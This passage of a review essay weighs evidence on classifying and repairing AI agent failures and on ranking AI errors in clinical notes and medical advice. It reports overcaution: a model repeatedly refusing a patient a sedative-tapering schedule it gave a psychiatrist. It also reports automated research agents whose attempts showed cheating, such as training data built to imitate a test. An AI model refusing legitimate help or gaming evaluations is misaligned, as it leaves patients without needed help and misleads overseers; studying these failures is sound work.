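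Models can find useful repairs without a taxonomy. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 models the transcripts of 62 failures from a simulated online retailer, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each model had to name one step and a replacement action, but did not have to categorize the error. The researchers restored the retailer's records to their state before that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they repeated this with the agent's original action.

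With repairs from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, the agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, compared with about 4.5% in the control. Repairs from the other models raised the success rate by 32 to 48 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Trying again was bound to do badly because Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agents kept repeating. Still, the comparison with the control is strong evidence that a specific correction can help, and the correction did not depend on a label.

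How often a model agreed with the others about where the error was turned out to be a poor predictor of how well it could repair the error. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the other models' most popular step in 87% of cases, but its repairs ranked eighth.

A mistaken repair can also be worse than none. In one case, an agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries, and its email about this was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email, and for each of them the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and the agent failed all five times. Repeating the original refund at the same step led to success three times out of five. In the formula, *m* can therefore be lower than the chance of success with no correction.

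*AgentDebug* does use categories. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy divides errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level errors. The debugging method tries to find the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. This raised success across household, research and shopping tasks by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from, say, 40% to about 50%. The figure combines the effects of finding, classifying and explaining the error, so it is better evidence for feedback than for the categories.

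An agent may explain its own failure wrongly and then keep relying on that explanation. *Honest Lying* (2026) tested two solutions on 16 tasks where this had happened. In the first, the agent had to quote the failed step, state the root cause and write a new plan. That prevented invented explanations on some tasks but produced no improvement on the hardest ones. In the second, a program extracted the failed actions from the transcript and added them to the agent's instructions. The paper reports that this worked better and that the agent solved additional tasks. An accurate record of what failed apparently helped more than asking the agent for a diagnosis.

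### Changing the software around the model

An engineer who uses a diagnosis to change the software can improve many later runs. Cemri and colleagues used MAST to improve ChatDev, the simulated software company. They found that the agent acting as product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement, which MAST classifies as disobeying a role. Clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a step that checks the work against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

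The comparison uses the same underlying model throughout, so a better model does not explain the gains. But it does not include a change aimed at a different category, or a general change that uses similar resources. Checking the work against the goal could help with many kinds of failure, so an engineer might well have added that check without a taxonomy. A gain of 9.4 percentage points would also be only about three tasks in a set of 30, the size of one of the paper's ChatDev collections.

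MAST helped the engineers notice a problem, but they still had to work out the fix, much as safety managers do with HFIX. Cemri and colleagues caution that isolated fixes are often not enough to make multi-agent systems reliable.

Cemri and colleagues later automated this kind of redesign using the lists AdaMAST generated. A search program repeatedly rewrote a multi-agent system's code, tested each version, and built on the better ones. In one condition, the program received a language model's free-text criticism of the failures. In the other, it received the categories of the failures, quotations from the transcripts, and patterns across problems.

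| Type of question | Test questions | Searches | Free-text feedback | Category feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 132 | 1 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 655 | 1 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| University-level science | 40 | 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Theorem-based maths | 30 | 4 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Reasoning about a text | 30 | 5 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

Category feedback did better on all five sets of questions, by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. On the two smallest sets, where the researchers repeated the search most often, it did better in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other. These consistent results are encouraging, and they are stronger evidence than there is for using the lists as checklists during a run.

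The results for the two largest sets each come from one search per condition, so the number of test questions does little to rule out a lucky redesign. The olympiad search chose its designs using only 20 practice problems. In one of the improvements that Cemri and colleagues trace to the categories, the judge had reported that the system was combining conflicting answers badly. In response, the program changed the checker's verdict from a pass-or-fail test to a way of raising an answer's score. The practice score rose from 0.50 to 0.55, which is one more problem out of 20.

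The category condition included quotations and patterns from several problems as well as category names, so the fairest tests of the categories compare different lists in the same format. On the olympiad problems, a search guided by MAST's fixed list reached 89.5%, which is 1.6 points above free-text feedback and 2.4 points below the generated list.

The losses of 2.2 and 4.5 points from using another subject's list came from the science questions. A matched list scored 37.8% in that test but 42.5% in the main comparison. This 4.7-point gap is larger than either loss, so the test is weak evidence that matching helps.

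Generating a list typically takes at least 17 model calls, not counting repairs or agreement tests. Those calls add little to a search that tests dozens of designs, but they would be hard to justify for a single failed run.

### Matched, mismatched and general remedies

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, come closest to measuring all three probabilities in the formula. They studied simulated household tasks, tasks that involve several apps, and questions about financial reports. They ran an agent on practice tasks of each type and identified one main kind of failure in each. The agent attempted impossible actions in the household tasks, lacked the right procedures for the app tasks, and broke strict format rules on the financial questions.

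The researchers then compared a remedy for the main failure with a general playbook of advice and with a remedy for a different failure. The last column below applies the break-even formula to their results. The success rates cover all tasks, including those the agent could have completed without help.

| Tasks | Matched | General | Mismatched | Accuracy needed for diagnosis to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
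| Household | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% | Anything above 0% |
| Apps, single tasks | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% | Any |
| Apps, all three tasks in a scenario | 53.6% | 50.0% | 46.4% | Above 50% |
| Financial | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% | Above 75% |

The financial tasks show most clearly why a correct diagnosis matters. The mismatched remedy there was about as useful as no help (38.0%), while the general playbook more than doubled the success rate. An overseer who could identify the right remedy only 70% of the time would do better with the playbook. On the household tasks, even an unreliable diagnosis would be worth trying. But the general and mismatched results there are identical to two decimal places, so they may be one result reported twice.

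The differences on the app tasks are less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap. The matched policy could also try a second remedy if the first failed the benchmark's check. An overseer of live work seldom has such a check.

These results are the best evidence that the kind of failure matters in choosing a remedy. But Wang and colleagues diagnosed each group of tasks once, using practice failures, and did not label individual runs. This approach could help a hospital if most of an agent's errors were of one kind, but it would help less if dropping constraints, misreading documents and giving up early were equally common.

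In a separate test on household tasks, giving the agent only the diagnosis did not improve its success rate, which was 38.8% with the diagnosis and 39.6% with no help. The full remedy raised the rate to about 90%. The remedy used hand-written rules to rank the actions available at each step, showed the agent the top 12, and included instructions for using them. The ranked list alone added only 3.7 percentage points, and the instructions alone slightly lowered the success rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from designing a remedy whose parts worked together, and an engineer would need more than the category name to do that.

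Wang and colleagues also tried choosing a remedy for the household tasks without diagnosis. They tested combinations from the full set of remedies and kept the one that performed best. This was as accurate as diagnosing first, but they had to search many more combinations. An overseer with a few remedies and a quick way to test them may find it simpler to try them all than to build a taxonomy. Diagnosis should be more valuable when there are many remedies or each test takes a lot of time or money.

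Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, also found evidence against giving an agent every piece of advice at once. Their software stores lessons from past failures outside the agent's instructions. When it detects a failure, it retrieves the matching lessons, then checks whether the agent recovered before storing a new one. Showing the agent the full collection lowered its performance, even when it could still retrieve the relevant lessons on demand. Apparently, advice about a failure can do harm when that failure hasn't occurred. This supports matching advice to the problem, though software could do that without a fixed list of categories.

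### Changing the model's training

Training can reduce a failure in every later run, but it can also damage unrelated abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten failures, including deception, hallucination and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods and testing them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

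Each failure had three to five tests that the agents used to improve their methods, plus one they never saw. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded the 2.4% with signs of cheating, such as training data designed to imitate a test.

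Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of about 150 methods. Picking the best of so many noisy scores overstates how well the winning method works.

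Clear categories helped here because each came with tests that showed whether a method worked. Methods developed with only one test did not generalise. "Dropped constraint" would need similar tests before anyone could train against it in this way, preferably covering doses, budgets and deadlines so that the model did not learn to check only doses.

But the researchers supplied the category in advance, so the agents never had to diagnose a failure. The main experiments also don't show whether training against one failure works better than training against another, or than a general method. In another experiment, agents trained two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, against all ten failures together and reduced all ten. So a developer may be able to use one training method for several categories, even if they still need separate tests to see which failures remain.

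Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis of failures on household tasks to design a two-stage training course for a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's success rate rose from 5.8% to 10.6% with one training method and to 8.0% with another. They ran each method only once. They also did not compare the course with ordinary training on the same tasks, so the improvement may have come from the extra practice.

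## What does a taxonomy for clinical use have to add?

Even if every category had a working remedy, a hospital would still have to decide which errors to fix first, and frequency is a poor guide. A language model that drafts clinic notes might get the clinic's address wrong in one note in ten and leave out a penicillin allergy in one in 2,000, but only the missing allergy could kill someone. Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Human Errors in Medication Adverse Event Improvement Priority*, make the same objection to ranking human errors by frequency. They used HFACS to find the causes of 25 medication incidents, then ranked the causes by severity and by the time and cost of fixing them.

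A clinical taxonomy needs a scale for how much harm an error could do and an estimate of how likely a clinician is to notice it in time.

### Invented and omitted content in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn consultation transcripts into notes in 18 experiments, most of which used different instructions. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The doctors also sorted invented content into four types. Fabrications were the most common (43%), followed by negations (30%), in which the note denies a relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned.

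*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real clinic visits at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe, a commercial tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They checked 356 of the drafts from their own visits and rated each error's severity from 0 to 5. The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as serious.

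| Study | Invented content | Serious | Omitted content | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, 450 notes | 191 sentences | 84 (44%) | 1,712 sentences | 286 (17%) |
| Taylor and colleagues, 356 notes | 41 notes | 9 (22%) | 64 notes | 7 (11%) |

In both studies, an invention was more likely to be serious than an omission. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to affect care. But omissions were so much more common in their data that serious ones outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one. A hospital that concentrated on inventions because each one is more dangerous would overlook most of the serious errors. (The count may exaggerate the gap, since several omitted sentences can concern the same fact.)

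The doctors in California found about as many serious inventions as serious omissions, possibly because they checked their drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, while Asgari and colleagues' reviewers had the transcript. An invented diagnosis is visible in the draft, but a doctor who has forgotten part of the conversation may not notice that it is missing.

Neither study reports a kappa, and only one rater assessed each California note. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing software they were testing. The error rates are also not a good guide to how often current models make these errors, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the California pilot took place in mid-2024.

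What counts as an invention also depends on the document. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* concerns explanations written for cancer patients, which need to add background that is not in the medical record. A taxonomy that treated every addition as an invention would count this necessary background as an error.

### Harm from advice

Medical advice from a model can do harm through errors of commission as well as omission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a test that measures both. It adapts 100 cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission. An error is potentially severe if the action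 was rated 1 or 9.

Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In one case, a cancer patient had had a severe reaction to a nivolumab infusion. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying the infusion again with extra medication.

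The share of omissions may be too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would not expect in a reply of this kind. The grader agreed well with physicians (a weighted kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians), but their agreement was on whether an answer contained an action, not on how much harm its absence would do.

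Agreement on harm is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but they counted three physicians' ratings as agreeing if they were within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. They partly made up for this by calling an error severe only when all three physicians did.

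The tests ran in May and June 2026, so they cover much newer models than the studies of notes did, but not models released that autumn.

Raters can also disagree about whether an omission did harm. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 scenarios in which a cautious answer could leave a patient in danger, and tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and a version of Claude Opus. In one scenario, a patient cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and has ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist made the request, it gave a schedule every time.

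Two model judges scored the answers under different instructions. Of 551 answers that one judge scored as harmful omissions, the other gave 477 a score of zero, and kappa was 0.014. Two physicians who used the second judge's instructions agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better judge would not necessarily have helped. Those instructions gave a low harm score to any refusal that pointed the patient to usable help. In Beesetty's maths study, the judge's instructions caused a similar problem.

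The remedy for an omission also depends on its cause. Claude Opus evidently had the information it withheld from the patient, so training it on more medical material would not help. Llama 4 did badly regardless of who asked, and may have lacked the information. Gringras chose the scenarios to create a conflict between caution and helpfulness, so the results do not show how common either problem is in ordinary use.

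### Errors in diagnostic reasoning

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds and give a diagnosis in each round. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled errors in the 17 models whose full reasoning was available, using categories from research on doctors. These include anchoring (sticking to a first impression despite contrary evidence), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) and search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation).

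The judge found errors in only 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning (8.8%). It rated ten of the 93 errors as high severity and none as critical. Yet across all 32 models, only 41.6% of the final diagnoses were fully correct, so most of the wrong or incomplete ones probably received no label. A likely reason is that the taxonomy excludes incomplete investigations and missed findings, which Braitsch and colleagues measured separately. In the last round, models requested only 25.7% of the available information, often leaving out the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. A hospital that looked only at the labelled errors would conclude that the reasoning was mostly sound.

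The researchers checked a random sample of 50 of the judge's assessments but did not report a kappa for the error labels. The kappa of 0.804 that they report is for a different judge, which graded the diagnoses and treatment plans.

Researchers can also measure premature closure without reading a model's reasoning. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and counted how often five models still chose one of the wrong ones. On one set of 500 questions, the models did so 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This test is easy to repeat on a new model, though patients' questions are rarely multiple-choice.

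Names borrowed from human psychology can suggest the wrong remedy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a doctor and a model can both show anchoring but fail on different patients. The doctor may have fixed on a first impression, while the model may be reacting to the order of information in the prompt. Reordering the prompt might help the model, but it is risky to assume that the two will catch each other's errors until someone has tested both on the same cases.

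The mix of errors also changes as models improve. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong diagnoses by seven older models into five causes, with a kappa of 0.859. Lack of knowledge explained 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which mostly came from misinterpreting or ignoring important clues. A hospital that had added a medical reference library to reduce Gemini's errors would have had to reconsider that fix after switching to Claude.

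### Will a clinician notice?

Hospitals usually treat a model's note as a draft for a doctor to correct, so the danger of an error depends partly on whether the doctor will notice it. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model-written drafts, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced doctor left it in. When the doctors wrote notes on the omission cases without the model, they left out the same item as the draft in 21 of 36 notes. The paper presents this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant, but it could also mean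 that these doctors would not have noticed the omissions in a draft.

Plausible errors are also difficult to catch. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and should return in three months. Six months is a normal interval, so the sentence looks correct, and the error is much harder to check for than a dose above a stated limit.

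Doctors can also discard good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it had made.

A hospital could estimate how noticeable each kind of error is by planting examples in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors correct, which would be more informative than a committee's guess.

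### Ranking errors by risk

Hospitals already combine severity, frequency and detectability in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a process step by step, lists what could go wrong, and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* describes how one hospital did this for tissue samples sent to the laboratory during surgery. A high detectability score means that staff are unlikely to catch the failure. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

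risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

The invented scores below are for a model that drafts clinic notes.

| Error in the draft | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinic address | 1 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Examination that did not happen | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Penicillin allergy left out | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Follow-up date too late | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |

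The most frequent error now comes last, which is an improvement on ranking errors by frequency alone. The scores can also help identify a remedy. If the pharmacy's software checked every prescription against a separate allergy record, the detectability score for a missing allergy might fall from 8 to 2 and its risk priority number from 160 to 40, with no change to the model.

The well-known objection is that these scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as amounts. A severity of 10 does not mean twice as much harm as a severity of 5. Suppose an occurrence score of 2 stands for one note in 2,000 and a score of 5 for one in 100. Late follow-up dates are then 20 times as common as missing allergies, and the two are equally hard to notice. The follow-up dates deserve priority only if a missing allergy does less than 20 times as much harm, and we can't tell whether it does from severity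 scores of 10 and 5. Very different problems can also get the same number. A trivial annoyance in almost every note (2 × 10 × 8) would score 160, the same as the missing allergy.

A sensible precaution is to review every error with a severity of 9 or 10 first, whatever its total. Another is to replace the ranks with estimated rates and explicit weights for harm. Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 mild errors and a moderate error as eight mild errors, so readers can at least see the judgement. But they chose those weights because the ranking of models stayed stable under them, not because of evidence about patients.

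Asgari and colleagues rate errors on a grid of likelihood and consequence instead of multiplying scores, but they leave out detectability. Their experiments were also too small to measure rare errors. The best set of instructions produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but that result is compatible with major omissions in up to about 11% of notes.

FMEA also takes a lot of staff time and relies heavily on expert judgement, as *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* points out. The hospital would have to redo at least the occurrence scores whenever the model changed.

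### Who applies the labels?

In research, the raters are often specialists with time set aside for the work, which few hospitals could arrange for every note. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist classified 115 disagreements between a model and an expert panel by clinical significance, and an independent oncologist relabelled 46 of them without seeing the first labels.

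The California survey was more practical because it took doctors a median of 38 seconds per note, but most completed fewer than the 20 assessments requested, despite reminders. A model can do the labelling instead, as in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, where clinicians designed and validated the scoring criteria and a model applied them. The hospital would still need clinicians to check a sample of the labels.

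Editing records are even easier to collect, but they are a poor measure of risk. The vendor in California recorded the share of words doctors changed, and the median was 9%. Correcting a tenfold overdose might change only one word, while tidying the style could change dozens. Doctors left 143 of 960 notes unedited, and the record does not show whether those drafts were accurate or nobody had read them carefully.

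Incident reports could reveal which errors get past the doctor. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* instead used accounts from Reddit, where clinicians described scribes that misheard patients or confused their sex. These accounts can suggest possible categories, but they are unverified and cannot be used to estimate an error rate. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes an exploratory project in which a language model classified 9,357 safety reports with high agreement. This could reduce the work of sorting reports, but it does not show that hospitals record an AI system's part in an incident. To establish that part, a report would need to include the original draft and the model version. Without the draft, an investigator could not tell whether the model left out an allergy or the doctor deleted it.

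This research shows little sign of an agreed standard. Asgari and colleagues adapted their grid from protocols for certifying medical devices, while the California hospital designed its survey with its own AI oversight committee. Neither describes a rule requiring particular error categories, and it is unclear whether any hospital or regulator has one for AI. Even researchers have rarely assessed harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients.
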